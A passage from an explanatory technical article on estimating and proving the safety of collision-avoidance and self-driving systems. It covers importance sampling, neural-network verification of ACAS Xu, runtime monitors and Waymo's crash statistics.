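The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to the scenarios in which the system fails. Every weight then equals *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. But constructing this proposal requires knowing *p* and every failure in advance, so practical methods approximate it in stages.

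The cross-entropy method starts with an adjustable distribution, draws a batch of scenarios from it and keeps the most dangerous tenth. It then refits the distribution to those scenarios, using the importance weights, and repeats until the system fails in enough of the batch. The name comes from the measure of how closely the fitted distribution matches the ideal one.

In the example with failures only above 4, the first batch comes from the standard normal distribution. Its top tenth lies above 1.28 and averages about 1.76, so the method centres the second batch at 1.76. The top tenth of that batch lies above 3.04 and has a weighted average of about 3.3, which becomes the centre of the third batch. More than a tenth of the third batch exceeds 4, so the method uses the actual failures to set the final centre at about 4.2. With large batches, three rounds are enough to find a good proposal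 automatically.

The engineers choose which shapes the fitted distribution can take. A single bell curve of fixed width can't concentrate on failures above 4 and below −4.2 at the same time. A mixture of several curves can cover both groups, but only if early batches contain dangerous scenarios of both kinds.

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, without fitting a distribution. For example, it can break a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. To estimate a collision risk, engineers might simulate 1,000 random encounters and find that the aircraft pass within 3,000 feet of each other in the closest 100. They then make small random changes to those 100 until they have 1,000 encounters within 3,000 feet. They reject any change that takes the aircraft outside that distance, and follow a rule that preserves the natural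 frequencies of the encounters. In the closest 100 of the new set, the aircraft might pass within 1,800 feet, and the engineers repeat the process from there. If the sixth step reaches the failure distance, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, from about 6,000 runs.

Each step has a relative error of at least 9.5%, so six independent steps would have a combined error of about 23%. The real error is larger because encounters made by altering the same original resemble each other. Plain simulation would need nearly 19 million runs to reach a 23% error.

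For systems that run over time, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to whole trajectories, so the program doesn't have to wait for a complete failure to develop from scratch. Both versions depend on a score that worsens as failure approaches. If a sensor cuts out without warning in an encounter that would otherwise have ended with the aircraft far apart, an early step may already have discarded that encounter.

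### Replacing most runs with a cheaper model

When each simulation takes hours, even 6,000 runs may be too many. Engineers can fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, to a small number of runs and use it to predict the results of the others. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result for an untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

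Counting the surrogate's failures would carry its mistakes into the estimate. Renganathan and Booth correct for this by splitting the failure probability in two:

*p* = *P*(surrogate predicts failure) + [*P*(simulator fails) − *P*(surrogate predicts failure)]

One method estimates the failure rate by adding a correction to the failure rate under a surrogate model. The surrogate's failure rate is estimated from a very large number of surrogate runs. The correction accounts for disagreements between the surrogate and the full simulator, and is estimated from the scenarios already run in the full simulator, where each disagreement can be observed. Both estimates use importance weights. The same full runs also improve the surrogate and the proposal distribution, whereas many older methods use separate runs for each task.

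One test of the method used an artificial function with two inputs and four separate failure regions. The five starting runs missed three of them, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. When the failure probability was 0.2%, the estimate settled after about 100 runs. When it was 0.009%, the estimate took about 200 runs to settle. Plain simulation would need about a million runs to estimate that smaller probability with a 10% error.

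The method keeps drawing some scenarios from the original distribution to avoid missing a region. That share shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the sampler eventually reaches every region. This guarantee holds only as the number of runs grows without limit, so the sampler could still miss a region after 200 runs. The tests also had only two to five inputs, whereas Parashar and colleagues described each driving scenario with 384 numbers. A surrogate fitted to a few hundred runs is likely to be much less accurate with that many inputs.

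### Estimating a crash rate for driving software

In driving, a scenario is a long sequence of choices by many road users. The weight of a run is the product of *P*/*Q* over every step, which can vary enormously between runs. If the proposal shifts a standard normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at each step, the average squared weight over one step is e^0.25, or about 1.3, where 1 would mean that all weights are equal. Over 50 steps it is e^12.5, or about 270,000, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

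In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note that existing methods do not scale to long sequences with many possible states. They use a proposal distribution that adapts to the current state of the simulation.

Another solution is to interfere only at critical moments. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to do this with dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful moments from the training data so that training concentrates on dangerous ones. They reported speeding up the evaluation of driving software by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

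*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Feng also co-authored, describes a later framework for outside testers. At each time step, the program scores every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle might make by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. If a vehicle has a 0.1% chance of cutting in and this would cause a crash one time in five, the score is 0.0002. The program adds up the scores for each vehicle, picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles behave naturally, so their factors in the weight equal 1.

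Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles in Michigan crash records. They had checked the simulated traffic by comparing that human rate with the crash rate of the simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles. Because they had also calibrated those drivers' errors to crash statistics, the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

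Plain simulation could have measured a rate this high, since observing 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million miles, and importance sampling would save far more simulated driving. But the method uses a model of human driving in place of the tested car to identify dangerous manoeuvres. As the car improves, its remaining failures may differ more from human ones, and the method would then sample them less often.

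The estimate also leaves out failures of perception, because the testers gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects.

The same project tested 14 driving skills separately, and Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the car hit them in 79% of the test cases. That figure can't be combined with the crash rate, because Liu and colleagues chose more cases from the dangerous end of the range and did not reweight the results.

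### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

The standard error of an importance sampling estimate can be badly wrong if the sample doesn't yet include the most important weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the failure probability that holds for any fixed number of runs. The method draws a share α of the scenarios from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the original distribution. This defensive mixture makes every scenario at least 1 − α times as likely as the original distribution does, so no weight can exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α).

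With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then no higher than

*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1))

where *Z* is the importance sampling estimate and *V* is the sample variance of the weighted results. The limit remains valid if the proposal misses a failure region, because the rest of the runs still come from the original distribution.

That protection requires many runs when failures are very rare. In the example with failures above 4, suppose half of 10,000 runs come from the original distribution, so *W* is 2. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.17%, and the whole limit is about 0.18%, more than 50 times the true probability. A better proposal can shrink *V* but not the last term. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in a million would take at least 17 million runs with this mixture, while plain simulation could do it with 3 million runs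 if none failed.

The method is more useful when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that failed to stay within its height limits in about 1.37% of cases. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the method's upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

### Checks a reviewer can make

A reviewer who receives only an estimate and its standard error can't tell whether the proposal was any good. The weights provide more information. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted failures would be about as informative as the ones in the sample:

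effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

If 99 failing runs have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, so the estimate depends heavily on one run. In the example with the proposal centred on 4, about 5,000 of the 10,000 runs fail and the effective sample size is about 1,800, which is large. But it is still about 1,800 when the system also fails below −4.2, because it is calculated only from the runs drawn, and none of them include those failures.

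The average weight over all runs, including those that pass, gives some warning of this because it should be close to 1. In the example, it would usually be less than half, because the sampler rarely visits disturbances below zero, which make up half of the original distribution. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also caution in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities from an accelerated simulation may be misleading. A low average doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, since the unvisited scenarios may all be safe, but it shows how much the engineers are assuming about them.

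Reviewers can also ask for estimates from several different starting proposals. A normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4 is a crude choice for the two-sided example, but 10,000 runs from it estimate the full 4.50 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 5%. The difference between this estimate and 3.17 in 100,000 would reveal the missing region. Repeating the run with the same proposal and a new random seed would miss that region again.

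Finally, engineers can loosen the definition of failure until plain simulation is practical, then check whether its estimate agrees with the one from importance sampling. If failure means a disturbance above 2 or below −2.2, its probability is about 3.7%, and 10,000 plain runs estimate that to within about 5% of its true value. An importance sampler centred on 2 would usually give only about 2.3%, because it would still miss the failures below −2.2.

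Espindle and colleagues made a similar check by estimating the probability of a near mid-air collision without TCAS. A million unweighted encounters and 500,000 weighted ones both gave 0.0030, and the weighted estimate converged much sooner. The agreement supports their weights and their sampling of close passes. It gives weaker support to the estimates with TCAS on, where TCAS caused about a fifth of the remaining near mid-air collisions.

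## Proving properties of a learned controller

Neural-network verification covers a whole set of inputs at once, whereas simulation tests only a sample. Engineers specify the set, such as every intruder position and speed within certain limits, and a property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the property. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before reaching either result.

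### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks combine ordinary multiplication and addition with a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A very small network might have one input and two ReLUs:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

The task is to prove that *f*(*x*) is at most 0.6 for every *x* from 0 to 1.

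The quickest method is to calculate interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each part can take. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the limit of 0.6. The bound is loose because the first ReLU equals 1 only when *x* is 1, while the second equals 0 only when *x* is 0.5 or less.

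The next step is to split the range at 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 0.5 the second ReLU is zero, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds for every input in the range. If the property had been that *f*(*x*) is at most 0.4, *x* = 0.45 would have been a counterexample.

The simplification in the second piece matters as much as the split. Interval bounds on the range from 0.5 to 1 still give an upper limit of 1, because they don't account for both ReLUs depending on the same *x*. With intervals alone, a verifier would have to cut that range into five pieces, each 0.1 wide, to bring the limit down to 0.6. Cutting the range this way becomes impractical with many inputs, as with the coverage grids described earlier.

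Verifiers can split on the ReLUs instead, since each is either on or off. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to handle most of the ReLUs without splitting on them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

This field began with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. Its table of turn advisories took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to copy the table in less than 3 megabytes.

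Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the controller issues the one with the lowest score.

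In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. (This is Guy Katz, not the Katz who led the 2025 review of collision avoidance systems.) They argued that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier testing could not rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. Previous verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 ReLU-like units.

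Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them not to match. It repeatedly adjusts variables that are out of bounds, then repairs ReLUs whose inputs and outputs don't match. It splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only after five repairs to that ReLU. It also tightens the bounds on every variable as it runs, which often shows that a ReLU can only be on or only be off. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

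| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time for settled cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
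| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not applicable |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours |

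The two properties were violated for different reasons. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had written a stricter property than they wanted. The violation after a "weak left" advisory was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already revealed this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

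Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their proof converts any problem in 3-SAT, a hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. A verifier's speed on one network is therefore a poor guide to its speed on another of the same size.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, most recently reported in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's ACAS Xu test checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Three verifiers settled every case within the 116-second limit for each, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. In 2017, some of these cases took days and others never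 finished.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each ReLU with straight lines. In the example above, the second ReLU is never less than *x* − 0.5, so *f*(*x*) is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the property without a split. A flat line at zero is also a valid lower bound, but it only shows that *f*(*x*) is at most 1. The program adjusts the slopes of such lines to get the tightest limit it can, and splits only when that isn't enough.

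The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each is a local robustness property, which requires the classifier to give the same label to every slightly altered copy of a single photograph. In some cases, only one pixel changes. Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but proving it doesn't show that the label is right or guarantee anything about other photographs.

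Smaller networks can be harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties for two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

Training a network to be easier to verify can help, but it has a drawback. One classifier in the competition, trained this way, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could also prove for only 66.0% of the images that small changes would not alter the correct label.

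### Proving that an advisory prevents a collision

The properties in the Reluplex study concern single outputs. A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead may still advise it too late or in the wrong direction. To prove that an advisory prevents a near mid-air collision, engineers also have to model the motion of the aircraft.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied formal proof to the version of ACAS X designed for large aircraft. Their hybrid model combines separate decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with equations for continuous motion. The ACAS X table was too large to put into the model directly, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of situations in which following it prevents a near mid-air collision. They proved that these regions are safe using the theorem prover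 KeYmaera X, then compared them with the table.

To find the safe region for a climb advisory, suppose that an aircraft has vertical speed *v*, accelerates upwards at *a* and then holds the advised speed *u*. The height it has gained after *t* seconds is:

*vt* + *at*²/2 while it is accelerating, and *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) afterwards

This is the lowest path that complies with the advisory, because the pilot may climb harder. An intruder is safe if it stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

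For example, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. One is flying level when it receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If its pilot responds at once and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, it will climb about 400 feet within those 17.5 seconds. It will therefore pass safely over any level intruder that started up to about 300 feet above it. If the pilot waits five seconds before responding, that limit falls to about 175 feet.

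The team checked the ACAS X table at its 648 billion stored points, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. The first check covered the roughly 196 billion points with no previous advisory. At about 15 billion of them, or 8%, the table's choice fell outside the proved safe region although another choice would have been inside it.

In one conflict with the same horizontal geometry as the example above, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changed course, the climbing aircraft would pass about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot levelled off at once and received no further advisory, the aircraft would pass about 30 feet apart. The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour through simulation and was working on a fix.

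The points are not weighted by how often they occur, and ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, so the 8% is not the share of encounters that end in a collision. To account for later advisories, Jeannin and colleagues derived a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the collision. Depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion points (0.005% to 0.14%) conflicted with these regions. Even some of these may be harmless, because the proof establishes only that situations inside the regions are safe.

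The comparison also covers only the stored points. In flight, ACAS X calculates its scores by interpolating between those points, so the table has only been tested against the regions that were proved safe. The model is also limited to intruders that fly in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses a different kind of logic that treats an encounter as a game, with the intruder as an independent player.

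### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent near mid-air collisions when they control an aircraft second by second. They made the problem as easy as they could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory instantly and exactly. If a system can't avoid collisions under these conditions, there is little reason to think it would be safe in worse ones.

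The researchers divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory, then worked backwards from each group. A program calculated every situation the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, ran the networks on those situations, and kept the ones in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no situations were left, which proved that group of collisions impossible, or until it reached a starting point more than 10 nautical miles away, where the system is not yet active.

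The program rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that the number of situations was finite. This let it verify the networks by running them, whatever their size or design. But a collision it found might exist only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one using the original networks without rounding.

Within about a minute, the search found collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, an intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks' advisory turned the aircraft back into it. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder changed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

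Using finer rounding, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise. The proof took 32 minutes. When they lowered the range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found that the original networks allowed a collision at 964. Even at the higher speeds, the proof doesn't cover the original networks. An engineer could make it apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, which would probably reduce performance slightly.

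Random simulation also found some collisions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 17 collisions. Across 150 million simulations, none of these collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the difference in altitude was changing, a batch of 1.5 million simulations usually found no collisions.

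These collisions don't give a failure rate, because they came from a search for failures. The networks were also early prototypes. Bak and Tran didn't test the original table, so they can't tell how many of the faults came from compressing it.

Sometimes engineers can reduce a closed-loop question to a single step. For a controller meant to hold a drone steady, they can look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that acts like energy and falls at every step until the drone settles. To show that it falls from every state in a region, they need to check only one step from each state, which an ordinary network verifier can do. In the 2026 competition, two verifiers settled all 80 cases of this kind for a simulated drone, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The simulation used a small network trained to approximate the physics of the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the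 real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

### What the proofs assume

The weight a proof deserves relative to other evidence depends partly on how well its assumptions hold. Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. The verifier itself usually uses floating point too. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error had grown too large, but its developers acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

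Rounding errors have caused verifiers to certify networks wrongly in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports images that were misclassified by networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, although a verifier had declared that no such images existed within the permitted changes. The paper also shows that someone who controls a network's design or weights can exploit rounding to mislead a different verifier. This matters to a company that relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

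A verifier that does its own calculations exactly would not fully solve the problem, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum has too many digits to store. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this to construct networks that behave well in most computing environments but flip their answers in a chosen one, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

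Those networks were built to deceive, but engineers can reduce the risk for an ordinary network by proving a stronger property than they need. In the worked example, the output never exceeds 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, so a rounding error would have to reach 0.1 to matter. Where a verifier supports it, engineers can also verify the network in the exact form, and on the same hardware, that the product will use.

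The verifier is also software and may have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a reported counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. In a test on vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, but the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tests.

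Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of requiring each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. This is becoming more important as AI writes more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was written over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, and had no incorrect answers in the main part of the competition.

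Perfect sensing is usually the hardest assumption to defend. The ACAS Xu proofs start from the true distance and angle to the intruder, whereas a camera-based system must estimate these from an image. One approach is to train a second network to generate the images and verify the two networks together. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The inputs to the combined network are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine verifiers settled all 60 of its cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may exclude conditions such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

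### Proving a small monitor instead

Engineers can avoid verifying a learned controller by adding a monitor, a small program that checks each of the controller's decisions and can override it. They then prove that the monitor keeps the system safe whatever the controller does.

The car in the earlier example needs 70 feet to stop from 30 miles per hour, including the distance it travels in the half-second before it starts braking. Suppose a learned planner makes a new choice every half-second. The monitor allows a choice only if the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle after carrying it out, and otherwise it brakes. Holding speed for the next half-second and then braking takes the same 70 feet. Speeding up by 10 feet per second every second for that half-second and then braking takes about 83 feet. With a stationary obstacle 80 feet ahead, the monitor would let the car hold its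 speed but would brake if the planner chose to speed up.

The proof works one step at a time. If the car can stop in time now, and the monitor allows only choices after which the car can still stop in time, then it will always be able to stop in time. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can have billions of parameters, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

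The safe regions for ACAS X could serve the same purpose. A monitor could check each advisory against them in flight and replace any that fell outside. Jeannin gave a talk at ECOOP 2016, a programming conference, on checking ACAS X advisories this way.

The table comparison suggests two difficulties for a monitor. If it required each advisory to be safe on its own, it would have overridden the table at 8% of the points with no previous advisory. At many of these, ACAS X was deliberately waiting to avoid a needless alert, so the monitor would bring back some of those alerts. The looser regions, which allow for later corrections, would cause far fewer overrides. But at about 2% of all the points, no available advisory met even the looser conditions, so the monitor would have had no proved alternative. A monitor has to act before the system reaches such a situation, and the other pilot may make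 that impossible.

A monitor also needs accurate information about the world. If the car's monitor relies on the same learned detector as the planner, neither will respond to a pedestrian the detector misses. A separate sensor, such as a radar that measures distance directly, reduces this risk, but engineers then have to find out how often it and the detector miss the same object.

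## Reading an operational record

Unlike proofs and simulations, an operational record doesn't depend on a model of the world. But the worst failures are often too rare for the record to show how frequently they happen, and the result depends on which human drivers or pilots the system is compared with.

### How much use without a failure is enough

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in each mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free miles that a car failing at that rate would get through them at most one time in twenty:

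(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The car therefore needs about 3/*p* miles without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to US road deaths. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death as evidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

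Any death raises the number of miles required. With one death the fleet needs about 4.74/*p* miles, or 435 million, and with two it needs 578 million. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving the original 275 million miles without a death.

Smaller improvements take far more driving to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet's death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release. Waymo has since accumulated a comparable mileage by carrying passengers.

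### Waymo's record on serious injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The percentages for each city imply that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

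The true rate could differ a good deal from one based on three crashes. If a fleet should have *m* crashes on average over some distance, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it has exactly *k* of them as e^(−*m*)*m*ᵏ/*k*!. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of *m* at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−*m*) (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 8.77

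The lower end is 0.62, the expected count at which three or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends of the interval by 58 gives 1.1% to 15.1% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

This interval does not account for error in the human benchmark of 58. The benchmark comes from billions of miles of human driving, so its random error is small, but it could be wrong for other reasons. Waymo's upper limit of 8.77 would exceed the true human figure only if the benchmark were more than 6.6 times that figure.

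The count of three could also be too low. Waymo relies on police reports to classify injuries as serious, and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the lower end of the estimated reduction would fall from 85% to 77%.

Waymo's figures to December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and implied about three serious crashes, compared with 38 expected for human drivers. Earlier figures, which covered about 100 million fewer miles, also implied about three. The additional miles therefore added none, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Missing police reports could account for part of that difference, since recent crashes are the most likely to lack one.

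### Why this mileage does not settle the question of deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is very close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings and Hastings, lists a fatal high-speed, multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) describes a fatal crash in the Phoenix area that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then struck and killed the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, which was after the June cut-off and outside the five areas.

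The Tempe crash began with the motorcyclist's mistake, but the human death rate also includes people killed because of someone else's mistake. Leaving such crashes out of Waymo's count but not the human one would bias the comparison.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human rate of 1.09 is well inside that range, so the data are consistent with a fleet far safer than human drivers and also with one more than twice as deadly. The comparison is also crude, because the human rate is based on people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

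Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. It also argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. That argument and the fall in serious injuries are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but they can't replace a measured death rate.

### Counting human and driverless crashes the same way

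Injury crashes of any severity are common enough to show how much the method affects the result. Waymo reports 0.67 of these crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The table shows the reduction calculated with other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Assuming 25% of human injury crashes go unreported, not 32% | 3.42 | 80% |
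| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.09 | 68% |
| Counting crashes, with no correction | 1.42 | 53% |

Waymo must report every injury crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure for human drivers by 0.68. This correction is uncertain (an older estimate cited by Kalra and Paddock was 25%) and may vary between cities. But Waymo applies no correction to crashes that set off an airbag, and its rate of those is also 82% lower than that of human drivers, so unreported crashes can't explain most of the difference.

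Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars should be compared by counting crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles. If a human driver hits a driverless car that has travelled 100 miles, the driverless car's company records one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car would seem twice as dangerous, although each vehicle crashed once in 100 miles. The table uses a national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, so its last two rows are approximate.

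Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into someone else, that crash does not count. Police data also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, so the comparison is fair, but neither rate includes this kind of harm.

### Choosing the roads, software and drivers to compare

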